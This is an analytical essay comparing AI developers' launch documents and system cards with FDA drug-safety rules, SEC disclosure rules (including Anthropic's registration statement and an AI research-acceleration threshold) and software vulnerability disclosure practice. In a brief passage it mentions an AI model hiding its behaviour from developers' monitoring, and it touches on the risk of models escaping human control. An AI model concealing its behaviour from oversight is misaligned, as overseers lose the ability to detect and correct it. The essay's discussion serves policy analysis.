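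There were only three withdrawals, so the new information usually changed how doctors should use a drug rather than whether they could use it. Brennan (2017) adds in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* that safety events were more common among drugs approved near a regulatory deadline, which fits what Daniel Carpenter's team had found in older data.

Most of the main trials behind these approvals enrolled fewer than 1,000 patients and followed them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. A trial of that size will usually miss a rare side effect. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,000 patients is

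1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^1,000 ≈ 18%

Once 100,000 people have taken the drug, about 20 will have suffered the harm. The pre-launch trial is too small to reveal this risk, however well the company runs it. A six-month trial also can't detect harm that takes two years to develop.

Downing and colleagues counted only the more serious events, so the labels outside their 32% figure may not have stayed accurate. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers drugs for rare diseases from 1999 to 2018 and counts every safety-related label change. By that measure, 69% of the drugs had at least one event during a median follow-up of under seven years. The share was 14.5% when only boxed warnings, suspensions and withdrawals were counted.

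*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports a similar pattern for 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit. Of these, 36 later had a safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. Most of the 36 received new warnings, six received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. The decision to allow a drug on sale is therefore usually right, but the label at launch is often incomplete about the drug's risks.

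### The studies that companies still owe

The FDA can make further studies a condition of approval or order them later, when a new risk appears. In 2007, Congress gave it the power to require safety studies, according to FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 new drugs the agency approved from 2009 to 2012 had at least one further study required at approval. Drugs, too, therefore normally launch with unfinished evidence, but the regulator decides what is missing and who must supply it.

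Each required study has deadlines for submitting the final plan, completing the study and delivering the final report. The company must report its progress every year. If it misses a deadline for a required safety study, it breaks the law unless it can show good cause.

As of 30 September 2024, companies had 1,636 required studies open and had fallen behind on 489 of them, according to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*.

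| Why the FDA required the study | Open | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|
| To investigate a possible serious risk | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| To test the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| To confirm a benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| To confirm results that came from animals | 18 | 0 |
| All | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |

The overall figure overstates how punctual companies are, because the FDA counts a study as on schedule if its start date hasn't arrived yet. Excluding the 616 such studies, companies were behind on 489 of 1,020, or 48%. The figure for studies in children also overstates punctuality, because when the FDA extends one of those deadlines, it treats the new date as the original. For other studies it keeps the original date, so an extension doesn't make a late study count as on schedule.

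Companies had submitted final reports for only 185 of the open studies that the FDA counted as on schedule. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*, incorrectly described the 70% as studies "submitted on time".

Older requirements better show whether companies complete the work. The FDA set 316 requirements in the 2018 fiscal year. Six to seven years later, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were behind schedule on another 24%. The FDA had released companies from 20%, which it does when a study is no longer feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the drug's application. Most of the rest were still under way or awaiting the FDA's decision on the final report.

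Companies did better on studies they had agreed to in writing but were not legally required to do. They had fulfilled 69 of the 100 commitments from the same year. This is weak evidence that voluntary promises work better than legal duties, because the two groups contain different kinds of study. A trial in children, for example, can be much harder to recruit for than a laboratory analysis. The commitments also had schedules that the FDA tracked, unlike the pledges AI companies made in Seoul.

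Tracking also has problems. Of 750 yearly progress reports due in the 2024 fiscal year, 101 never arrived. The FDA updates a public database every quarter, but it did not release its figures for September 2024 until 24 April 2026, according to its notice, *Report on the Performance of Drug and Biologics Firms* (2026).

The records may also be wrong. After the 2007 law, an outside consultancy checked the FDA's backlog of older studies. The agency's drug centre had listed 63% of them as not yet started, but the consultancy put the share at 14%. Companies had already submitted final reports for 36%, more than twice the share in the original records. Some of the apparent delay by companies was therefore poor record-keeping or slow review by the regulator.

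### AstraZeneca's vaccine results

The label rules did not apply to one of the best-known recent disputes over early drug results, because AstraZeneca announced the results in a press release before applying for US approval. *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (22 March 2021) reported that the Covid-19 vaccine the company had developed with Oxford University was 79% effective against symptomatic illness. The trial had about 32,000 participants in the United States, Chile and Peru.

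Vaccine efficacy compares the risk of illness in two groups:

efficacy = 1 − (risk with vaccine / risk with placebo)

An efficacy of 79% means that vaccinated people had 21% of the placebo group's risk of falling ill. The estimate depends on how many participants fell ill, and only a small fraction did, so a few dozen doubtful cases can change it noticeably.

An independent board of 11 experts monitored the trial and saw the full results before AstraZeneca did, because companies normally don't know which participants received the vaccine until the board recommends releasing the data. According to The Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021), the 79% figure came from data up to 17 February, and the board had called it "unstable" because many possible cases still needed review. Data up to 16 March gave 75%, and resolving 33 outstanding cases, as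 the board had urged AstraZeneca to do, could have lowered the figure to 69%.

Late on Monday, the board wrote to AstraZeneca and government officials that the company had chosen the most favourable figure over the most recent and complete one. Early the next morning, the US institute responsible for infectious disease research made the concern public. AstraZeneca replied that it had fixed the February cut-off in advance, that newer results were consistent with the announcement, and that it would publish them within 48 hours (Kahn, 2021, *AstraZeneca’s U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap*). On 25 March, University of Oxford (2021) announced the revised figure of 76%, also calling it consistent with the first.

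The company had a reasonable defence of the 79%. Fixing the cut-off in advance stops a company from waiting to count cases until the result looks good. The final figure was only three points lower, and slightly above the 69% to 75% that the board had expected from newer data. BloombergQuint reports that AstraZeneca's executives were stunned because nobody had raised the concerns with them before the letter. But the board had already warned about the unstable data, even if it had not discussed the press release with them.

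But the cut-off doesn't explain why AstraZeneca left the newer evidence out of its announcement. A person familiar with the matter, cited by The Nation Thailand, said the company had shown officials a preliminary analysis on the Sunday suggesting that the result would hold with more data. AstraZeneca could have published 79% with the cut-off date beside it, and added that newer data pointed to a slightly lower figure and 33 cases were still under review. Readers would then have been less surprised by 76%, and the board would have had much less to object to.

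AstraZeneca had already had trouble with a headline figure in November 2020, when it announced an efficacy of 70.4% from earlier trials. Kahn explains that this figure combined 62.1% among people who received two full doses with about 90% in a much smaller group whose first dose was half the planned size. Nobody in the smaller group was over 55. The average was correct, but it didn't describe either dosing schedule, and there were no results for older people, who were most at risk from Covid-19, on the schedule that looked best.

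Stephen Evans, a professor of pharmacoepidemiology in London, thought it would be better for public health to wait until regulators had assessed the full results. But in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2021), he accepted that stock-market rules seem to require press releases when trial results affect share prices. An AI launch document is more like AstraZeneca's press release than a drug label, since the developer usually publishes it without an outside check of all the data.

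### How much of this applies to AI

The largest difference between drug regulation and AI is the FDA's review. Doctors can rely on a drug label partly because the FDA, which can refuse approval, has compared it with the evidence. An AI developer could copy the label's format, including a boxed warning, and still choose which results to put in the box. AI also has no equivalent of the board that challenged AstraZeneca. METR, for example, had to rely on what OpenAI told it about the company's internal results.

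Some of the label rules are useful even without a regulator, because readers can check whether a developer has followed them. They can see whether a summary refers to numbered sections, whether results have a cut-off date, and whether test scores are separate from reports from actual use. A developer that publishes scores from an old checkpoint while holding worse results from a newer one would repeat AstraZeneca's mistake. A cut-off date would at least prompt someone to ask about newer results.

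AI models also change much faster than drugs. A drug's active ingredient stays the same after approval, so ten years of safety reports all concern the same substance. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra. If later research on an AI model took as long as drug studies do, it would often arrive after most users had moved to the model's successor.

Drug regulation partly addresses this by requiring a company to list side effects known from chemically related drugs of the same class, where they apply, even if its own trials didn't find them. Similarly, an AI developer could assume that a new model has its predecessor's known weaknesses until tests show otherwise. This assumption will sometimes be wrong, because retraining can remove a weakness or create a new one, but it is safer than saying nothing about those weaknesses.

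AI developers can also learn from use much faster than drug companies. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 5% chance of appearing in 500 test runs, but it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. A developer that monitors use and can recognize the behaviour could find in a week what might take a drug company years. This makes long delays harder to excuse, although privacy limits what a developer can inspect, and a model that hides its behaviour may go undetected.

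The third difference is in what the tests measure. AstraZeneca's trial counted cases of the illness its vaccine was meant to prevent. A test of virology knowledge gives only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and there is no accepted measure of how likely a model is to escape human control. Drug companies sometimes rely on indirect evidence too, such as whether a tumour shrinks rather than whether patients live longer. If the FDA approves a drug on indirect evidence, the company must describe the uncertainty about its benefits in the section on approved uses, near the start of the label's full text. The same practice would suit most dangerous-capability evaluations, because nearly all their scores are indirect evidence.

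The record on later drug studies gives reason to doubt AI developers' promises of further results. After six years, drug companies had fulfilled only about a third of the 2018 requirements, despite fixed dates, yearly reports and a regulator that could act against them. Some of their reasons for falling short, such as trouble recruiting patients, won't apply to most AI tests, which are also much shorter. But a developer that promises more results without a date faces far less pressure to deliver them, so its launch document should be safe to rely on even if the later report never appears.

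## How do securities rules divide the first announcement from the full filing?

American securities law lets a company announce its results before it files the full report, and often before its auditor has finished checking them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, accepts an early, incomplete statement as long as it doesn't mislead investors, and usually sets a deadline for the fuller one. A drug company, by contrast, must show the FDA its complete trial results before the first sale.

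### The earnings release and the report behind it

Most listed companies announce their results in a press release a few weeks after the quarter ends. The SEC doesn't require the release, but a company that issues one must send the agency a copy on Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. The quarterly report (Form 10-Q) or annual report (Form 10-K) follows, and the largest companies have the shortest deadlines.

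| | Earnings release | Quarterly report | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None for the release; copy to the SEC within 4 business days | 40 or 45 days after the quarter | 60, 75 or 90 days after the year |
| Outside check | None required | Auditor's review | Full audit |
| Signed certification by the chief executive and finance chief | No | Yes | Yes |

In a review, the auditor mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense. In an audit, the auditor also tests the underlying records and gives an opinion on the accounts. The two executives certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no false or misleading statement and presents the company's finances fairly. Knowingly signing a false certification can be a crime.

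A company normally "furnishes" its earnings release to the SEC but "files" its annual report, and it takes on more liability for what it files. Investors who relied on a false statement in a filed annual report can sue under section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act, and the company then has to prove that it acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was false. Furnished documents are exempt from section 18. Filed reports also become part of the legal documents for many later share sales, where a company can be liable even for an honest mistake. A furnished release becomes part of those documents only if the company chooses to include it.

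Neither label protects a company that lies. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general anti-fraud rule, covers press releases and interviews as well as filings, but investors must show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. An honest error in an early release therefore carries fairly little legal risk. California's SB 53 treats AI developers similarly by exempting statements about catastrophic risk that are reasonable and made in good faith.

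The quarterly schedule was still in place in late November 2026. On 5 May, the SEC had proposed letting companies report every six months instead, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The new Form 10-S would require the same types of information as the 10-Q, according to Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). It would be due 40 or 45 days after the half-year, and its figures would be reviewed by an auditor but not audited, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*.

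A proposed US federal rule would let companies file reports twice a year instead of quarterly. A company that switched could still issue a press release every quarter, but no filed report would promptly follow the first- and third-quarter releases, so investors would have to wait months to check them. No federal rule proposal has ever generated so much opposition, according to Zach (2026), in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent*. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented an argument by faculty at the business school that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

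### When the announcement comes before the end of the audit

Groupon, an online discount company, announced its results for the last quarter of 2011 in February 2012. Seven weeks later it revised them, because customers were claiming more refunds than it had allowed for, especially on expensive deals. The revision reduced revenue by $14.3 million, or about 3%, but increased the quarter's net loss by $22.6 million, or more than half. The first announcement was therefore a reasonable guide to Groupon's sales but not to its losses.

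Such gaps became more common after American auditing standards tightened in 2004, because audits took longer but many companies kept announcing their results at about the same time as before. *The Unintended Consequences of PCAOB Auditing Standards Nos. 2 and 3 on the Reliability of Preliminary Earnings Releases* (Bronson, Hogan, Johnson and Ramesh, 2011) linked announcing before the end of the audit to a higher chance of a later revision. *The Incomplete Audit at the Earnings Announcement* (Marshall, Schroeder and Yohn, 2019) linked a less complete audit to lower-quality financial reporting.

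The link doesn't prove that early announcement causes the errors. A company with messy accounts needs a longer audit and is more likely to get a figure wrong, much as the FDA may spend the longest reviewing the most doubtful drugs. But counting revisions could understate the harm. Once a company has published a profit figure, its managers have a strong reason to resist changing it, and the auditor has to decide whether a borderline error is worth arguing over. An AI developer's staff could face the same pressure if a test that was unfinished at launch later contradicted the launch document.

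### Reporting a cyberattack before the facts are in

Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which the SEC added in July 2023, is a rule for reporting cyberattacks when information is incomplete. As adopted, it gives a company four business days to report an attack after judging it material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must make that judgement "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the attack. The notice describes what happened, when, how far the attack reached and how it is likely to affect the business. The company may leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and the US Attorney General can postpone the notice if publication would threaten national security or public safety.

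If the company doesn't yet know one of the required facts, it must say so in the notice and then file an amendment within four business days of finding out. This rule prevents a company from withholding a fact once it knows it, but sets no deadline for finding it out.

Microsoft filed a notice under Item 1.05 on 19 January 2024, a week after detecting that state-backed hackers had accessed the email accounts of some employees, including senior leaders. It reported no material effect on its operations and said it had not yet determined whether the attack was likely to affect its finances materially. On 8 March it amended the notice to report that the hackers had used what they stole to reach some of its source code and internal systems, and were still trying to get further. It had still not determined whether the financial effect was likely to be material.

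The amendment made the attack look much worse, but it didn't make the January notice false, because Microsoft had said what it didn't know. However, Microsoft had filed the notice under an item meant for material incidents without having judged this one material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, the SEC official in charge of company disclosure, asked companies to report such cases under a different item so that investors could tell a precautionary notice from a confirmed one. AI developers have the same problem when they give a model a high risk rating as a precaution, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, because readers need to know whether the developer found the risk or just couldn't rule it out.

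In May 2025, five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05, arguing that early publication can help attackers and confuse the market. The concern about attackers would also apply if an AI developer used its launch-day announcement to describe a weakness in its safeguards that it had not yet fixed.

### A short prospectus with a fixed order

When an investor buys into a mutual fund, the fund can deliver a summary prospectus of a few pages in place of the full one. The SEC has allowed this since 2009, and it prescribes both the contents and the order:

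1. the fund's objective
2. its fees
3. its main strategies, main risks and past performance
4. its managers
5. how to buy and sell shares
6. tax
7. payments to brokers and other intermediaries

A fund can't add other material to its summary, so it can't open with its best year. Investors see the fees before the returns. Each summary covers only one fund, which is stricter than Google's 2025 plan to publish one technical report per model family.

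The full prospectus must be online when investors receive the summary, with links from sections of the summary to the relevant detail. The fund must send a free paper copy to anyone who asks. The fund can incorporate the full prospectus into the summary by reference, but every required item must still appear in the summary itself.

The summary prospectus only saves readers time. The full document already exists, so the summary doesn't come early as an earnings release does. An AI developer could therefore copy the summary's order and links on launch day for results it already has, but would need something closer to the cyberattack notice for results that are still pending.

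### Silence and half-truths

Companies don't have to publish everything investors would like to know. Macquarie Infrastructure owned tanks that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and investors sued because it hadn't warned them how much business it might lose under an upcoming international rule restricting the sulphur in ships' fuel. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone doesn't break the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements. Investors must identify something the company said that was misleading because of what it left out. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared silence to a child not mentioning that he ate a whole cake, and a misleading statement to the child admitting only that he had dessert.

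A company can mislead people by describing a danger as possible when it has already happened. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in 2018 that its risk factors had not materially changed, although it had found a software flaw that exposed users' private data. On that reasoning, a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue in 2021.

If the rule applied to AI launch documents, it would matter most in the summary. OpenAI, for example, left the UK AI Security Institute's worrying results out of the summary at the front of the GPT-6 Astra card but reported them elsewhere in the card. A court would probably consider the whole card, but most readers see only the summary, so a developer should also ask whether the summary would mislead them by itself. By that test, OpenAI should have included the institute's results in the summary.

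### Anthropic's threshold

When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it included a safety finding in its registration statement, one of the most legally demanding documents a company writes. A company must file this statement, which includes the prospectus for investors, to sell shares to the public for the first time. It can amend the statement while the SEC reviews it, but can't sell the shares until the statement takes effect.

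The finding concerned a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's safety framework. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed.

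Anthropic's public position changed several times in seven weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal measures do not show a sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| 26 October | Original registration statement | The company might recognize a significant acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened in the past, and the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
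| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

In the second amendment, Anthropic based its conclusion on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The system card from the day before covered a single model, so Zinner concludes that both statements can be true. But a customer who read only the card would have seen only the less worrying statement. If Anthropic had already reached its conclusion about the company as a whole, it could have prevented this by adding one sentence to the card. Anthropic did write in the card that it would publish more on the overall trend "soon", but it gave no date.

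Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes even the narrower statement. He accepts Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but thinks the model should have triggered the AI research threshold. METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI research at Anthropic was already going almost twice as fast.

The registration statement carried the greatest legal risk. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who buy the shares can sue if the statement contained a material error, or omitted a material fact that the rules required, when it took effect, which for Anthropic was 18 November. Leaving something out is therefore riskier here than under Rule 10b-5. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, although its directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that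 they investigated properly. The special protection Congress created for companies' forecasts doesn't apply to a first public offering.

This liability may explain a change Anthropic made in its amendment of 2 November. On 26 October, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had presented late recognition of an acceleration as something that might happen. In the amendment, the company acknowledged that it had happened before. Lawyers who remembered the Alphabet case would have had good reason to insist on that acknowledgment, whatever the safety staff thought. The amendment also contained Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) understandably put the loss in the headline and the new safety text further down.

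The risk of liability didn't lead Anthropic to publish its evidence. Zinner notes that the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. He also found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. Anthropic did tell investors that its conclusion rested on expectations, but whether that was enough detail is a question a court would consider only if someone sued.

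### Where the comparison fails

Securities law protects investors, who may welcome news that frightens the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning from Anthropic that it would lose to rivals if it failed. An investor could therefore take the news about the threshold as a sign that the plan was working. A week after the announcement, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share. The company sold the shares at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Many things affect the price of an offering, but the disclosure evidently didn't deter buyers.

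Securities rules cover harm to outsiders mainly when it could cost the company money. A model that made it slightly easier to build a biological weapon would endanger people who own no shares, and they couldn't sue under section 11. SB 53 does concern danger to the public, but only California's attorney general can seek its penalties. Investors who overpaid because of a false statement can recover money, but money is a poor remedy for a catastrophic attack, so an honest mistake about safety can't be treated as lightly as one in an earnings release.

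AI safety also lacks an equivalent of accounting standards. Two auditors who examine the same sales records should arrive at roughly the same revenue, but nobody has comparable rules for deciding whether AI has doubled the speed of research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well. The outside check is also weaker, because an auditor writes its own opinion, whereas METR (2026) discloses that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for the Mythos 5.2 card before METR approved the final text. An executive's signature on a system card would show who was responsible for it, but wouldn't make the measurements more reliable.

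More liability might not produce clearer warnings. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic tried to sound like a normal company in its original filing, mentioning the risk of human extinction only briefly among pages of repetitive boilerplate. A long list of everything that could go wrong is useful to a company's lawyers because it makes it harder for investors to claim they weren't warned, but it is much less useful to a hospital deciding whether to let a new model read its patients' records.

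The biggest difference is timing. Before the public could buy a share, Anthropic amended its registration statement three times in 22 days, and it still warned on the cover of the third amendment that the information was incomplete and might change. When OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores, people had been using the model for almost three weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) has the same date as the models' system card, so customers had no time to study the safety findings before launch. Investors, by contrast, had eight days between the news about the threshold and the registration taking effect. An AI developer could give its customers a similar interval by publishing a draft card a week before release, without affecting the testing it has already finished.

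## How does vulnerability disclosure decide what to say first?

In software security, the first public statement about a flaw usually leaves out how the flaw works. Those details would help attackers as well as users, so researchers hold them back until users have had a chance to protect themselves or a deadline has passed. Doctors and investors, by contrast, are generally better off with more information sooner.

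### Why researchers hold back details

A full description of a flaw lets the company that makes the software (the vendor) write a patch, customers judge how urgently they need it, and other researchers check that it works. But an attacker can use the same description against everyone who hasn't installed the patch.

The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds the flaw tells the vendor privately, and both keep the details secret until a patch is available. Traditionally the vendor decides how long that takes. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, explains in its policy why it gave up that approach. Google's researchers had followed it for more than a decade, but many fixes took over six months and vendors never fixed some flaws.

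Keeping a flaw secret also protects users only while attackers don't know about it, and the team had growing evidence that attackers were finding many of the same flaws. Google Project Zero (2026) reports that one of its researchers took less than two days to find a flaw in Dolby's audio software, which is used across Android. A skilled attacker might have found it just as quickly.

Attackers study patches to work out what they fixed. Defenders rarely have time to do this, so withholding the details for long after a patch is released mostly keeps defenders from learning them.

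### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix.

| Situation | When the full details become public |
|---|---|
| The vendor releases a fix within 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| The vendor needs up to 14 days more and commits to a date within them | Day 120 at the latest |
| The vendor has no fix and none is imminent | Day 90 |
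| Attackers are already using the flaw | The deadline is 7 days instead of 90 |

The team publishes at the deadline even if users are still unprotected. It argues that turning one of its reports into a working attack takes so much skill that anyone able to do it could find other flaws. By Google's own count, it had extended the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for the processor flaws known as Spectre and Meltdown.

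Since 29 July 2025, Project Zero has also published a short notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team's Tim Willis described the notice as "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It names the vendor and product, and gives the dates when the flaw was reported and when the 90 days run out.

Willis wanted to shorten what he calls the upstream patch gap, such as the delay between a chip maker fixing a flaw in its software and phone makers passing on the fix. With a public notice, a phone maker knows there is something to ask about. He acknowledged that vendors whose software goes straight to users may get unwelcome attention for flaws that only they can fix, but he said they were now a minority of the vendors the team reports to.

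### One flaw, from notice to full details

On 24 November 2025, a Google Project Zero researcher reported a serious flaw in Google's Pixel 10 phone. The entry in the team's public tracker for 2025 identified the product only as "Pixel 10", so an attacker learned almost nothing about where to look. The 90-day disclosure deadline was 22 February 2026.

Google rated the flaw as high severity and patched it after 71 days, in its February update. The policy allowed the team to release the technical details a month later, and Google Project Zero (2026) published a longer account in May. The researcher noted that Android had never patched one of their driver flaws within 90 days until then. A driver is software that controls hardware. The tracker shows that three flaws in an earlier Pixel driver had each taken about 200 days to patch.

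The Dolby flaw shows why a fix on time may not be enough. The tracker lists a fix time of 83 days, which meets the deadline but measures only the time until the first known device received the fix. According to the security blog HackingPassion, the details became public on 15 October 2025, Samsung patched its phones on 12 November, and Google patched the Pixel on 5 January 2026. Pixel phones therefore remained unpatched for 82 days after the details became public. Willis hoped the notices would close this kind of gap.

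The trackers for 2025 and 2026 show how often vendors met the deadline. The table leaves out 2026 reports whose 90 days had not run out by 3 November, when Google Project Zero last updated the 2026 tracker. Including the ones already fixed would have made vendors look faster than they are.

| Outcome | Reported June to December 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed within 90 days | 24 | 37 |
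| Closed in 91 to 104 days | 9 | 3 |
| Closed later | 4 | 0 |
| Open after the deadline at the last update | 1 | 6 |
| No fix date given | 1 | 0 |
| All | 39 | 46 |

Vendors closed 72% of these reports within 90 days, or 86% including the 14-day grace period. From February 2015 to July 2025, the equivalent figures were 85% and 97%. The new figures may slightly overstate how many flaws vendors fixed, because a report also counts as closed when the vendor decides not to fix the flaw.

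There is no sign yet that the early notices have made vendors fix flaws faster. The notices may still have helped, since the recent sample is small and the team has focused on chips and drivers, which may take longer to fix. Even 72% is far better than drug companies' record on the studies they owe the FDA, although fixing a known flaw is usually a much smaller job than running a clinical trial.

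### Schneier's reservations

In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier welcomed the extra pressure the notices put on vendors but worried that a notice with no indication of severity could cause "unnecessary panic". He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when its researchers reduce confidence in competitors' products.

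The tracker's entries partly resolve the point about neutrality. Five of the six overdue flaws from 2026 were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, so the notices embarrass Google too. But Google still chooses where its researchers look, and 33 of the 44 flaws still within their deadline in November were in Apple's software.

Willis had anticipated the worry about panic, and hoped that by 2025 people no longer found the mere existence of a flaw surprising or alarming. That hope is reasonable for a flaw in a phone, which the next update will probably fix, but it is less reassuring when most of the internet depends on the flawed system and nobody can fix it quickly.

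### Europe's three steps

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers of software and connected devices to report, in stages, severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

| Step | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notice | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
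| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notice |

In the early warning, the manufacturer need only report that an exploited vulnerability exists and, where applicable, list the EU countries where it knows the product is available. The fuller notice adds the general nature of the flaw and of the attack, what the manufacturer has done, and what users can do. In the final report, the manufacturer must describe how severe the flaw is, what is known about the attackers, and how the fix works.

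All three go to a national computer security response team, normally in the country where the manufacturer has its main EU base, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes them on to its counterparts in the other countries concerned, but may delay this if sharing them more widely would be a security risk. In rare cases, even ENISA receives only an outline at first.

The public doesn't automatically see these reports. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for telling users, but the national team can inform them itself if the manufacturer is too slow.

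The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. Until then, the manufacturer has no deadline for that report, although the national team can ask for a progress report. Under the Act, reporting a problem does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability, so manufacturers have one less reason to wait until every fact is certain.

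### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They also said the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of waiting several years.

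They did not name the affected algorithms and said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also gave no date for a fuller account. They had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

The public had known for three days that something was wrong. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning of a "significant threat", which the agency attributed to the companies' discoveries and to existing concern about quantum computers. But in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day, the NSA said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

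Both statements can be true, because an adversary can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later. Changing the encryption may therefore be urgent even if nobody can break it this week. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported the two notices together, but a reader who saw only one would have had a very different idea of the danger.

Other people tried to fill in the missing details. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his company had received a briefing. Prince told people to assume that two widely used types of cryptography, RSA and elliptic-curve, were affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's advice that common elliptic curves were probably in trouble and that RSA might be good enough for now.

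Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quote a US official saying that people didn't need to hoard food. Anthropic had added to the confusion on 30 November by publishing an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical.

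The companies had good reasons to withhold the method. No patch exists for a weakness in the mathematics, so everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them, which can take years. A 90-day deadline would have expired long before most users were safe. Even the name of an algorithm might help an attacker with a powerful AI model decide where to search, whereas a product name like "Pixel 10" reveals very little.

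Secrecy has drawbacks too. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could do the same, and according to the statement, American labs are not the only ones doing this research. Outsiders also can't check the companies' assurances. According to the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), a complete attack that runs in a few hours is easy to verify, because the researchers can share the code for anyone to try. In July, Anthropic had published detailed accounts of two other cryptographic findings, neither of which affected any system in use.

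The December statement was almost the reverse of a Project Zero notice. The companies told readers how serious the problem was and what to do about it, but not which algorithms were affected or when more information would come. They could at least have promised an update by a certain date, even if they could only say then that the details had to stay secret. That promise would have given everyone else a reason to wait for news instead of guessing, without giving attackers any technical help.

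### When should an AI developer withhold a safety finding?

Project Zero's notice has only four facts, but it is useful because one of them is a deadline, so readers know when to check back and can tell if the vendor is late. An AI developer with unfinished tests could publish an equally short notice on launch day, listing the test, the model, the start date, and the date the results are due.

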